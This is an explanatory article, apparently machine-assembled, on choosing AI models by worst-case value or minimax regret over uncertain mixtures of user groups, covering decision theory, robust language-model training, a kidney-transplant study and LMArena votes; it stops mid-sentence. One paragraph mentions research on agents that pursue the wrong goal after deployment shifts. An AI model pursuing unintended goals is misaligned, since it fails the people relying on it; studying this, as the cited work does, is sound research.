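# Choosing an AI model when the mix of users is uncertain: worst-case evaluation over population mixtures

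## The problem: one choice of model, many possible mixes of users

Worst-case evaluation over population mixtures is a method for choosing between AI models when nobody knows exactly who will use them. An ordinary evaluation averages scores or votes from a sample of users. This method keeps the scores of different kinds of users separate, considers every mix of users that differs from the sample by no more than a stated amount, and judges each model by the mix on which it scores lowest. The tools come from statistical decision theory and from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a branch of operations research concerned with choosing the option with the best worst-case value over a set of probability distributions.

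A model's average score depends on how well it serves each kind of user and on how many users of each kind took part. Two teams can therefore test the same two models, measure everything correctly, and still rank the models in opposite orders because one team recruited mostly English speakers and the other did not.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked for such reversals in votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to a prompt and pick the better one. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random with larger groups more likely, would disagree about which model is better. The five pairs with the most disagreement had rates of 42% to 47%. For example, non-English voters favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash over Opus 4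 Thinking, although Opus was the stronger model overall. The pooled result for these five pairs depends heavily on who happened to visit the site, but they are the extreme cases, so they don't establish that rankings in general are this fragile.

### Groups, mixtures and yardsticks

A group is a part of the user population in which the evaluator measures performance separately: speakers of one language, say, or people over 65, or programmers asking for code. A mixture, written w, lists the shares w₁, w₂ and so on that the groups have in a population. No share is negative and together they add to one. The observed mixture, w0, is the one in the evaluation data. If a model scores sₖ in group k, with higher scores better, its average on a population with mixture w is

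w·s = Σₖ wₖsₖ

and the average that an evaluation normally reports is w0·s.

The total variation distance between two mixtures is the share of the population that would have to change groups to turn one into the other:

TV(w, w0) = ½ Σₖ |wₖ − w0ₖ|

If the groups' shares change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the absolute changes are 0.10, 0 and 0.10. Half their sum is 0.10, so a tenth of the population has moved. Without halving, everyone who moved would be counted twice, once for leaving a group and once for joining another. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) does not halve the sum, so a radius of 0.20 in its notation is a radius of 0.10 here.

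The ambiguity set contains all the mixtures one wants protection against. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it generally as a family of distributions consistent with whatever structural or statistical information is available. Khalaf and colleagues use all mixtures within a fixed total variation distance of the observed one:

W(ρ) = all mixtures w with TV(w, w0) ≤ ρ

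The number ρ is the tolerance, or ambiguity radius. At ρ = 0 the set contains only the observed mixture, and at ρ = 1 it contains every mixture, including populations made up of a single group. In between, ρ limits how many people can move between groups, but not which groups they join. Equally large increases in Polish and Icelandic speakers therefore count the same, even if everyone involved thinks one of them is very unlikely.

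Given the set, there are two common yardsticks. A model's worst-case value is its lowest average on any mixture in the set:

V(ρ) = min over w in W(ρ) of w·s

Its regret on a particular mixture is how far it falls short of the best available choice for that mixture. For model m, with the maximum running over all candidates m′,

R(m, w) = max over m′ of w·s(m′) − w·s(m)

and its worst-case regret is the largest value of R(m, w) over the set. A model has zero regret on a mixture where it is the best candidate, however poorly it scores there. One can choose the model with the highest worst-case value (the maximin rule) or the one with the lowest worst-case regret (the minimax-regret rule). Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, remarks that people sometimes confuse these rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

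Both are old. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, called a decision rule minimax if it makes the largest expected loss over all possible states of the world as small as possible. He thought this reasonable when the probabilities of the states, called the prior, are unknown. With scores in place of losses, the same rule is maximin. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, replaced the loss with the shortfall from the best act in each state. He disliked the name "regret" for this shortfall, finding it "charged with emotion", and said that Wald had more than foreshadowed the idea. Gamma-minimax is intermediate between having one known prior and having none: the statistician specifies a set of plausible priors, called Gamma, and guards against the worst of them. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) credits it to Herbert Robbins in 1951 and notes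 that it becomes ordinary Bayesian averaging when Gamma contains a single prior and Wald's minimax when Gamma contains all priors. If groups are states and mixtures are priors, W(ρ) is such a Gamma, and ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 give these two extremes. In operations research, Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and they find theoretical support for it in the maxmin expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989).

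### The scores have to stay put

All of this assumes that the groups' shares can vary while each group's score stays fixed. Khalaf and colleagues make the same assumption about votes, where each group's table of wins and losses stays fixed and only the weights on the tables change.

This is a strong assumption because a group's score is an average over the people in it. Suppose a model scores 0.80 among English speakers because the sample held equal numbers of experienced users, who give it 0.90, and beginners, who give it 0.70. If beginners later make up four fifths of the English speakers, the score drops to 0.74. The share of English speakers hasn't changed, so the total variation distance is zero, but the model does worse than expected at that distance. A larger ρ may leave enough slack to cover the drop, but this isn't guaranteed.

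If every group's score stays within ε of its measured value, the worst-case value is off by at most ε. Regret can be off by as much as 2ε, because it compares two models and both can drift. Small drifts can change the ranking when the candidates are close. If two models' average scores are one point apart, their order reverses when the better model's average falls by just over half a point and the other's rises by the same amount.

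Finer groups help. For example, splitting English speakers into beginners and experienced users turns the change inside the group into a change of shares, which ρ covers. But each group then has fewer people, which makes its scores noisier. Other kinds of drift are harder to handle this way, such as when users learn what a model is good at and bring it different tasks, or when the developer updates the model.

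Some future users may also belong to groups that nobody evaluated. For missing data in general, Manski recommends starting with no assumptions about the missing part. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share u of future users belongs to an untested group, the overall average then lies between (1 − u)m and (1 − u)m + u, where m is the average among tested groups. With m = 0.72 and u = 0.05, the range is 0.684 to 0.734. Collecting more votes from the tested groups does not narrow this range.

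### The worst mixture in closed form

Finding the worst mixture sounds like a search through infinitely many populations. With total variation distance it takes one line. Imagine an adversary who may move a share ρ of the population between groups and wants the model's average as low as possible. Moving a share x from group j to group k changes the average by x(sₖ − sⱼ). No move costs the model more per person than taking someone from the group with the highest score and putting them in the group with the lowest. So the adversary spends the whole allowance on that one move, and

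V(ρ) = w0·s − ρ(max s − min s)

The worst-case value is the ordinary average minus ρ times the spread. This holds as long as the best-served group has a share of at least ρ, because the adversary can't remove more of a group than its share.

Gotoh and colleagues derive the same expression for losses and measure robustness by the coefficient of the radius, which is the rate at which performance falls as the population drifts. Evaluators can then plot average against spread for each candidate and see how much average performance they would give up for a given gain in robustness, without first choosing ρ.

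Once the best-served group is empty, the adversary starts on the next best. The average keeps falling, more slowly, at a rate equal to the second-highest score minus the lowest. This goes on group by group until everyone is in the worst-served group and V(ρ) equals min s. Kuhn and colleagues give a formula that covers all these stages. Translated from losses into scores, it is

V(ρ) = ρ · min s + (1 − ρ) · (average score among the worst-served 1 − ρ of the population)

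In words, the adversary replaces the best-served ρ of the population with people from the worst-served group and leaves everyone else alone.

The spread ignores how large the groups are. A group with a score of 0.40 lowers V(ρ) through the spread by the same amount whether it holds 10% of users or 0.1%. One noisy score in a tiny group can therefore determine the whole penalty, and with many small groups the lowest measured score will tend to be too low by chance. This happens because we measure distance by total variation. Gotoh and colleagues show that for smoother distances, such as relative entropy, the penalty at small radii is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores across the population, so a tiny group usually matters much less. They warn that a decision that is robust under one distance can be fragile under another.

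### Two models, worked in full

Take three groups and two models with these scores:

| Group | Observed share | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.66 | −0.26 |
| Average on w0 | | 0.72 | 0.71 | +0.01 |

A's average is 0.01 higher than B's. A does very well with the majority and badly with group 3, while B performs nearly the same across groups.

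Start with worst-case value. A's spread is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and B's is 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06. Both models serve group 1 best, and its share is 0.70, so for any ρ up to 0.70

V of A = 0.72 − 0.40ρ

V of B = 0.71 − 0.06ρ

The two worst-case values are equal when 0.34ρ = 0.01, or ρ ≈ 0.029. If more than about 3% of users might move, B has the better worst-case value. Both lines fall more slowly past ρ = 0.70 and reach their lowest values at ρ = 0.90, 0.40 for A and 0.66 for B.

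For regret, the last column of the table is all one needs. With two candidates, the regret of A on a mixture is B's lead there, or zero if A is ahead. An adversary working against A shrinks A's lead by moving people from group 1 (+0.08) to group 3 (−0.26), a loss of 0.34 per unit moved. A starts 0.01 ahead, so

worst-case regret of A = 0.34ρ − 0.01

once ρ exceeds 0.029, and zero before that. An adversary working against B does the opposite and moves people from group 3 to group 1, so B's worst-case regret begins as 0.01 + 0.34ρ. But group 3 holds only 0.10 of the population. When it is empty, at ρ = 0.10, B's worst-case regret is 0.044, and the adversary has to draw on group 2, where each unit moved adds only 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. From there

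worst-case regret of B = 0.044 + 0.18(ρ − 0.10) = 0.026 + 0.18ρ

until group 2 is empty as well, at ρ = 0.30. Setting 0.34ρ − 0.01 equal to 0.026 + 0.18ρ gives 0.16ρ = 0.036, so ρ = 0.225. The mixtures themselves confirm it. At that tolerance A's worst mixture is (0.475, 0.20, 0.325), where A averages 0.630 and B 0.6965. B's worst mixture is (0.925, 0.075, 0), where B averages 0.7185 and A 0.785. The gap is 0.0665 in both.

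| ρ | Worst-case value, A | Worst-case value, B | Worst-case regret, A | Worst-case regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.710 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.029 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.680 | 0.704 | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| 0.225 | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.080 |

For every tolerance between 3% and 22.5%, the two rules recommend different models, even though they use the same scores and the same ambiguity set. Whether B is "the robust choice" therefore depends on both the rule and the tolerance, and the claim is incomplete without them.

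The ranking flips early because A and B have the same best-served group and the same worst-served group, so the same mixture, (0.70 − ρ, 0.20, 0.10 + ρ), is the worst one for both. Ranking them by worst-case value is then the same as ranking them by their average on that mixture. A company that picks B at ρ = 0.10 acts as though it knew that group 3 would double. The possibility that group 1 grows instead, which would widen A's lead to as much as 0.044, does not affect the choice. Wald proved more generally that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the Bayes solution for what he called a least favorable prior.

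Regret accounts for both possibilities, which is why the choice based on it switches from A to B only at a large ρ. As long as neither adversary runs out of people to move, the two models' worst-case regrets contain the same term, 0.34ρ, so the model with the higher observed average has the lower worst-case regret. A loses its advantage only because group 3 is small and the adversary working against B runs out of people to move from it early.

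### Which yardstick to trust

Savage thought worst-case value untenable as a general rule for statistics, and gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Anyone who ranks acts by their worst outcome throws the ladder away whatever tests suggest, because any policy that sometimes uses it has a worst-case expected value below −1. Ranking by worst-case regret instead can make the tests matter. Suppose a test errs 5% of the time in either direction. Using the ladder only if it passes has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.10 if it is sound, whereas always throwing it away has a regret of 2 if it is sound.

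I think the objection is decisive only near ρ = 1.

With a modest tolerance, the calculation still depends on the observed shares, w0. New data on who the users are will update w0 and can therefore change which model is chosen.

The order of two models by worst-case regret can depend on which other models are candidates. At ρ = 0.10, A beats B on worst-case regret, 0.024 against 0.044. Now add a model C that scores 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 in the three groups. On the mixture (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), C averages 0.73 and A only 0.68, so A's worst-case regret rises to 0.05. B's stays at 0.044, so adding C makes the rule recommend B, even though C has the highest worst-case regret of the three, at 0.10. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, considers the objection and concludes that it is not a sound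 reason to dismiss minimax regret. That seems right for a company choosing among models it could deploy, since C is then a real option that it gives up by choosing another model. The conclusion is harder to accept for a public leaderboard, where anyone can change the order of the other models by submitting a new one.

The benchmark used to calculate regret also matters. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) measures regret against the best decision in each state separately, then averages over the prior. Here, the equivalent benchmark is an operator who can send each group to its own best model, which gives scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.66. At small tolerances, the worst-case shortfall is then 0.046 + 0.26ρ for A and 0.056 + 0.08ρ for B, so the choice switches from A to B at ρ ≈ 0.056. This benchmark suits a service that can recognise a user's group and route accordingly. For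 a company that must give everyone the same model, the shortfall includes the loss from not routing users by group, which no candidate can avoid.

Savage did not think minimax regret could be defended unconditionally either. He found the rule acceptable, roughly, when the maximum regret it guarantees is small compared with that of the serious alternatives. At ρ = 1, choosing B meets that condition fairly well, because B's maximum regret is 0.08 and A's is 0.26. At ρ = 0.20, the maximum regrets are 0.058 for A and 0.062 for B, a difference much smaller than the sampling error in most evaluations.

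In a near-tie like that, splitting users between the models gives a lower worst-case regret than either model alone. If 48% of users, picked at random from every group, get B and the rest get A, the worst-case regret at ρ = 0.20 falls to about 0.030. The split does not improve on the better model's worst-case value, because the same mixture is worst for both models and the result lies between their values of 0.640 and 0.698. Manski describes the same contrast for medical treatments, where minimax regret leads to splitting patients between treatments and maximin does not. The gain is in the average over the whole population, so a member of group 3 who is assigned A still gets a model that scores 0.40.

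## A language model for unknown topics: why regret can be a better yardstick than loss

Developers train a language model on one mix of text, and users later bring it text in other proportions. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) studied a stark case by training models on a mix of restaurant reviews and news, then testing them on reviews alone. The groups here are topics, and the models are measured by loss instead of score, so lower is better. The models are long out of date, but the work still matters because the researchers ran into a problem that any worst-case method has to deal with, that some groups are harder than others for every model.

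The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When 90% of the training text was newswire, the perplexity rose to 43. Every training set contained the same 500,000 review sentences, and the 10% mix added 4.5 million news sentences, so a shortage of reviews doesn't explain the increase. The researchers attribute it to the training objective. A language model has to divide a fixed total of probability among all possible sentences, and a model that fits the mix faithfully leaves only about a tenth of it for reviews.

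### The worst mixture of topics

Their remedy, topic CVaR, takes its name from conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst fraction α of cases. Topic CVaR trains the model for the worst mixture of topics that overlaps enough with the training data. A mixture w qualifies if

α wₖ ≤ w0ₖ for every topic k

so no topic's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.2, a topic with 10% of the training text can grow to 50%, and a topic with 20% can become the whole test set.

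This ambiguity set and the total variation ball W(ρ) allow different mixtures. The ambiguity set can include mixtures at a total variation distance of up to 1 − α from the training data, so with α = 0.2, as much as 80% of the text can move to other topics. But a topic that starts at 1% can only reach 5%, whereas in a ball with ρ = 0.10 it can reach 11%. Topic CVaR therefore protects against large changes among the common topics, but not against a rare topic becoming common.

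The worst mixture is again easy to find. Suppose three topics have shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and losses of 30, 40 and 60, with α = 0.2. The adversary first raises the hardest topic to its limit of 0.50. The next hardest has a limit of 1, so it takes the remaining 0.50, and the easiest gets nothing. The average loss rises from 35 to 50. During training, the algorithm keeps a running average of each topic's loss, recomputes this mixture at every step and gives sentences from the hardest topics up to 1/α times their normal weight.

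The method doesn't need to know which corpus a sentence came from. Oren and colleagues used a standard topic model to sort the sentences into ten clusters, and the results were close to those obtained with the true corpus labels. At the 10% mix, topic CVaR cut perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, about half of the increase that the news had caused. It also cut perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

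Training became unstable when α was small, so Oren and colleagues used α = 0.2 whenever reviews made up less than 20% of the training text. At the 10% mix, reviews could then fill at most half of the worst mixture, so the test set, which was all reviews, lay outside the ambiguity set. The model still improved on it. A badly chosen α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, and the cautious value of 0.2 raised it by about 2 points when the training text was all reviews and no protection was needed.

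Grouping sentences by topic was essential. When the researchers let the adversary pick individual sentences, perplexity went above 80, because the worst fifth of a corpus can consist of garbled sentences that no user would write.

### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

News sentences vary more than those in restaurant reviews, so even a perfect model would have a higher loss on news. If the adversary chooses topics by loss alone, it picks news every time, and the model trains almost entirely on news even though it may have little left to learn there. This defeats the purpose in this experiment, where reviews were the neglected topic.

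Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss any model could achieve on it. A topic then counts as bad if the model does much worse on it than it could. The usual loss in language modelling is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a sentence. With this loss, the difference between the model's loss on a topic and the lowest achievable loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the topic's true distribution and the model's. Without the subtraction, the model was less robust as the share of reviews fell.

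Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so the method estimates it with a bigram model for each topic, which predicts each word from the one before it. Bigram models are much worse than the Transformers in the experiment, but this does no harm if the error is equal on every topic, because adding the same constant everywhere doesn't change which topic is worst. If bigram models fall further short on news than on reviews, however, the method subtracts too much from news and trains on it too little.

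The corrected loss is close to regret, but it compares the model with a set of specialist models, one per topic, as in the earlier benchmark where an operator sends each group to its own best model. The corrected loss is therefore at least as large as regret on every mixture, and equals it when the mixture contains only one topic.

### Minimax regret as a training objective

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) made regret the objective in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. Minimax regret optimization picks, from the models available to the learner, the one whose largest regret over a family of test distributions is smallest. Ordinary DRO instead picks the model whose largest average loss is smallest. Minimax regret optimization applies Savage's rule to a model learned from data, with distributions as the states of the world.

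Their first example shows how much regret and loss can differ. The task is to estimate the mean of a distribution under squared loss, and the learner can only answer 0.3 or 0.6. The distribution either always produces 0.1 or is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1.

| Estimate | Loss, constant | Loss, coin | Worst loss | Regret, constant | Regret, coin | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
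| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Worst-case loss selects 0.6, which has a regret of 0.21, and minimax regret selects 0.3, which has a regret of 0.03. The coin has a loss of at least 0.25 whatever the learner answers, so it is the worst case for both estimates. DRO therefore compares the estimates only on the coin, where their losses differ by 0.03, and not on the constant, where their losses differ by 0.21. On mixtures of the two distributions, 0.3 has the lower loss as long as the coin makes up less than 87.5% of the population.

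The contrast would be greater if the learner could give any answer. Minimizing worst-case loss would then give 0.5, the coin's mean, whether the constant were 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. With the constant at 0.1, minimizing worst-case regret would give 0.3, halfway between the two means.

The same thing can happen when a company compares finished models. Suppose one model scores 0.40 among users with very hard questions and 0.90 among everyone else, while a second scores 0.42 and 0.70. If the hard questions could make up the whole population, the second model has the higher worst-case value because of its 0.02 lead on them, and its 0.20 deficit among everyone else has no effect. A small tolerance, ρ, limits this problem. With hard questions at 20% of the observed mixture, the second model has the higher worst-case value only when ρ exceeds about 0.71. Oren and colleagues faced the full problem because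 their ambiguity sets were so large.

Agarwal and Zhang also constructed a case that goes the other way. There are two distributions and three models, with these losses (ε is a very small number):

| Model | Loss on P₁ | Loss on P₂ | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret selects f₂, while DRO selects f₃, which is nearly as good as f₂ on P₁ and far better on P₂. Agarwal and Zhang say f₃ is arguably the right choice, and that seems correct.

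The trouble comes from f₁, a specialist that is perfect on P₁ and useless on P₂. It sets the benchmark on P₁ at zero, so f₂ and f₃ both have a regret of about 0.5 there, and minimax regret chooses between them by the tiny difference ε. Without f₁, the worst regret of f₃ would fall to ε and minimax regret would choose it too. The example with models A, B and C showed the same dependence on irrelevant alternatives, but it is more damaging here. A lottery over models would help. Drawing f₁ with probability 5/11 and f₃ otherwise lowers the worst-case regret to about 0.27.

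Regret is the better yardstick when groups differ in how difficult or noisy they are, but it can mislead when the benchmark for some group comes from a model that nobody would give to all users. Evaluators can check for this by looking at which model sets the benchmark on each worst-case mixture. Luck can also inflate the other models' regret, because the best measured score among many candidates tends to be too high, especially in small groups.

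In AI safety research, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to agents that pursue the wrong goal when deployment differs from training. It proves, in its reinforcement-learning setting, that a policy is near-optimal under every possible distribution shift if and only if it approximately minimizes the maximum expected regret. This equivalence requires that a single policy can be near-optimal everywhere. When groups of users have conflicting tastes, no single model can be near-optimal for all of them, so even the best one has some regret.

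### How much data the guarantee needs

A model that minimizes worst-case regret on a sample may have a higher regret on the population. Agarwal and Zhang bound the difference. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and n is the number of data points, then with high probability

worst-case regret of the trained model ≤ lowest achievable worst-case regret + O(B/√n)

The O notation omits constants and terms that grow with the complexity of the model class and with the logarithm of the number of test distributions. B, the upweighting factor, caps how many times more common any data point can be in a test distribution than in the training distribution.

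For group mixtures in a total variation ball, B is easy to work out. A data point from group k counts wₖ/w0ₖ times as much under mixture w as under the observed one. The most that the adversary can do for group k is to move the whole allowance ρ into it, so

B = the largest value of (w0ₖ + ρ)/w0ₖ over all groups = 1 + ρ/(smallest observed share)

as long as no group would grow beyond the whole population. With ρ = 0.10, a group with 10% of the data gives a factor of 2 and a group with 1% gives a factor of 11. The smallest group therefore sets B for the entire evaluation. Taken at face value, keeping B/√n constant when B goes from 2 to 11 requires about 30 times as much data.

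That is too pessimistic. The full theorem replaces B/√n by √(σ²/n) + B/n, again up to complexity terms, where σ² is the average squared weight of a data point. B now has n under it instead of √n, so it matters much less in a large sample. When the adversary moves ρ from group j to group k,

σ² = 1 + ρ²/w0ₖ + ρ²/w0ⱼ

The table below uses ρ = 0.10, a sample of 10,000, and a donor group with 70% of the data. The last column, n/σ², is the size of an unweighted sample that would estimate an average equally well if individual scores vary by the same amount in every group.

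| Observed share of the growing group | Upweighting factor | σ² | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.06 | 9,400 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.11 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 2.01 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 11.0 | 900 |

A 1% group effectively reduces the sample by about half, and a 0.1% group reduces it by more than nine tenths. Small groups are still the main source of error, but they do severe damage only when their share is well below ρ². Evaluators can use this as a rough test of whether a group is large enough to keep separate at their chosen tolerance.

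For squared loss and a convex class of models (one in which the average of any two models is also in the class), Agarwal and Zhang prove a bound whose extra term has two parts, one of order B/n and one of order √(r·B/n), where r is the lowest achievable worst-case regret. The error shrinks at the faster rate of B/n only if r is close to zero, meaning that one model suits all the test distributions almost perfectly. Otherwise, the trained model's regret is at most a constant multiple of r plus a term of order B/n. They also show that, under the same assumptions, DRO's worst-case loss in some cases approaches the optimum no faster than 1/√n. Regret is easier to estimate than loss because subtracting a benchmark removes the noise that the model and the benchmark share.

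One hard-to-measure group can also weaken the guarantee for every group, because the bound uses the largest error over all the test distributions. Agarwal and Zhang offer a variant that divides each distribution's regret by a measure of its statistical uncertainty before taking the maximum. With this variant, if one model is best on all the distributions, each distribution gets a bound that depends only on its own weights. However, the method tolerates larger regrets on the mixtures that are hardest to measure, which are those dominated by small groups.

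### Why the worst mixture is at a corner

The theorem assumes a finite list of test distributions, while a total variation ball contains infinitely many mixtures. Convexity closes the gap. Take a mixture w that lies between two others, w = tu + (1 − t)v. A model's own loss on w is the weighted average of its losses on u and v. The benchmark behaves differently, because one model has to serve all of w, whereas u and v can each have their own best model. The lowest loss on w is therefore at least the weighted average of the lowest losses on u and v, and subtracting it gives

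Regret(w) ≤ t·Regret(u) + (1 − t)·Regret(v)

Regret is convex in the mixture, so a mixture that lies between two others can't have higher regret than both of them. Regret over the ambiguity set therefore reaches its maximum at a corner, a mixture that doesn't lie between any two others in the set.

If every group has a share of at least ρ, the corners of W(ρ) are the mixtures in which the adversary moves the full ρ from one group to one other. With K groups there are K(K − 1) of them, so ten groups give 90 corners. The three models A, B and C from the earlier example have six to check at ρ = 0.10. In scores, where higher is better:

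| Move of 0.10 | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 to 2 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.725 | C |
| Group 1 to 3 | 0.680 | 0.704 | 0.730 | C |
| Group 2 to 1 | 0.740 | 0.712 | 0.665 | A |
| Group 2 to 3 | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.700 | B |
| Group 3 to 1 | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.660 | A |
| Group 3 to 2 | 0.740 | 0.714 | 0.690 | A |

A's worst-case regret comes from the second row, and B's and C's come from the fifth. No other mixture within the tolerance produces a larger shortfall.

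At ρ = 1, the corners are the populations made up of a single group. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves this case for squared loss, showing that the worst regret over all mixtures of the training groups equals the worst regret in any single group. Someone who wants protection against every possible mixture can therefore look at the groups one at a time. This result also means that the specialists' benchmark of Oren and colleagues and the single-model benchmark of Agarwal and Zhang lead to the same worst case at ρ = 1.

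### Why minimizing regret can still be hard

Finding a model's worst-case loss means maximizing a linear function of the mixture, which standard solvers do quickly even when the set of mixtures has a huge number of corners. Finding its worst-case regret means maximizing a convex function, which may require checking the corners one by one. If 20 groups start at 5% each and every share can vary between 4% and 6%, the set has 184,756 corners. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that, for general convex uncertainty sets, even computing a solution's maximum regret is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

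*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) shows a similar divide for ambiguity sets that limit how far the data points can move. For one simple class of losses, it proves that computing the worst-case regret is NP-hard, although computing the worst-case loss is tractable. For strictly convex quadratic losses, under the usual squared version of the Wasserstein distance, plain training on average loss already minimizes the worst-case regret at every radius, so the robust method adds nothing. These sets aren't group mixtures, so the theorem doesn't carry over, but the earlier two-model example behaved similarly at small tolerances.

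None of this need worry an evaluator with a short list of finished models. Instead of searching for the worst mixture first, one can take the rivals one at a time. Against a fixed rival, the shortfall is linear in the mixture, and the closed form from the total variation ball applies:

worst-case shortfall = the rival's average lead on w0 + ρ × (its largest lead in any group − its smallest)

again provided that the group from which people leave is large enough. Against A, model C has leads of −0.20, 0.30 and 0.55 in the three groups and an average lead of −0.025. At ρ = 0.10 this gives −0.025 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.05, as in the table. The largest such figure over all rivals, or zero if none is positive, is the worst-case regret. Fifty models need 2,450 of these sums.

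Training a model means choosing among infinitely many candidates, and finding the benchmark for each mixture requires a training run. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of the distributions on which the current model has high regret, then trains a new model on the reweighted data. At the end, it draws at random from the models trained in all the rounds. To keep the optimization error below the statistical error, they suggest n² rounds, where n is the number of data points. For 10,000 data points, that means 100 million training runs.

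Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this with far less computation for a finite number of groups in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*. Their simplest method trains one model per group, uses it to estimate that group's lowest loss, and then trains a shared model against those fixed benchmarks. They note that Oren and colleagues had used much the same approach. A second method runs all the steps side by side, so training can stop at any time. Its error after t steps with m groups falls at a rate of about √(log m / t), which is close to the best possible. These guarantees require the average loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which it isn't for neural networks, including language models trained on human preferences. Minimax regret is still a sensible objective for these models, but there is no proof that training will find the minimum.

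### Kidney transplant centres

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, tested the idea on medical records by predicting the number of years from a kidney transplant until the organ failed or the patient died. The groups were transplant centres, which differ in their patients, care and record quality. From more than 200 centres in the United States, they chose the 100 with the best data. These centres had between 210 and 1,255 patients each and 41,799 in total, all of whom had eventually experienced a failure.

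They fitted linear regressions by four methods: ordinary pooled regression, minimizing the worst-case loss, minimizing the worst-case regret, and maximizing the lowest share of variance explained in any centre. In each of 30 repetitions, they set aside 100 patients per centre for testing and recorded the highest regret at any centre.

On the original data, the four methods had similar worst-case regrets, and pooled regression did slightly better than the rest. The centres differed in how patient characteristics related to survival and in how predictable survival was, but apparently too little for a robust method to help.

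Mo and colleagues then altered the data from the centre with the largest regression errors. First they added random noise to its outcomes, as if its measurements had been poor. The worst-case regret of the method based on worst-case loss rose much faster than that of the others. Then they changed how strongly patient characteristics affected the outcome there, as if follow-up care had been different. Pooled regression and the explained-variance method deteriorated considerably. Minimax regret matched or beat the other three methods under both kinds of change.

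Mo and colleagues' theory for linear regression explains this pattern. A single group's best model minimizes the worst-case loss if that group is so noisy that the model gives every other group a lower loss than the noisy group can ever have. The data from the other groups then have no influence on the solution. The coin in Agarwal and Zhang's example is such a group. Minimax regret never selects a single group's best model unless all the groups have the same one. If the patient characteristics have the same covariances in every group, the minimax-regret solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the groups' best coefficients, just as 0.3 lies midway between 0.1 and 0.5.

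One weakness is that only the groups on the ellipsoid's surface determine its centre. Noisy outcomes no longer give a group extra influence, but unusual coefficients do, and small groups are more likely to look unusual by chance. In the kidney data, the smallest centre had only 110 patients for training.

The case for regret in this study depends on the altered data. Mo and colleagues chose the centre and the kind of change, and their theory says regret should handle those changes well. On the unaltered records, ordinary regression would have been a slightly better choice.

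Freni and colleagues got a similarly modest result from 1990 census data on house prices in the 25 largest Californian counties. They trained random forests on 20 counties at a time and tested them on the other five. The forest trained for minimax regret behaved much like an ordinary forest, with a lower worst-case error in one of the five splits and a higher one in the other four. The forest trained for worst-case loss beat the ordinary one in four splits. The comparison favours training for loss because the researchers scored every method by its highest squared error, not its regret. But an operator who cares about the absolute error in the worst county would score them the same way, and minimizing worst-case loss worked better for that purpose.

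## LMArena: hedging between models across language groups

Visitors to LMArena vote between two models instead of scoring each one. The site picks the models at random and names them only after the vote. These votes can't show whether one group of users is harder to serve than another, and in the earlier cases such differences were the main reason to prefer regret to loss. Khalaf and colleagues used the votes to study what a company should offer when it doesn't know which mix of languages its users will speak. Their answer can be a lottery, in which the company draws a model at random with set probabilities.

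### How votes become a ranking

Leaderboards usually turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model i one number, its strength θᵢ, and assumes that

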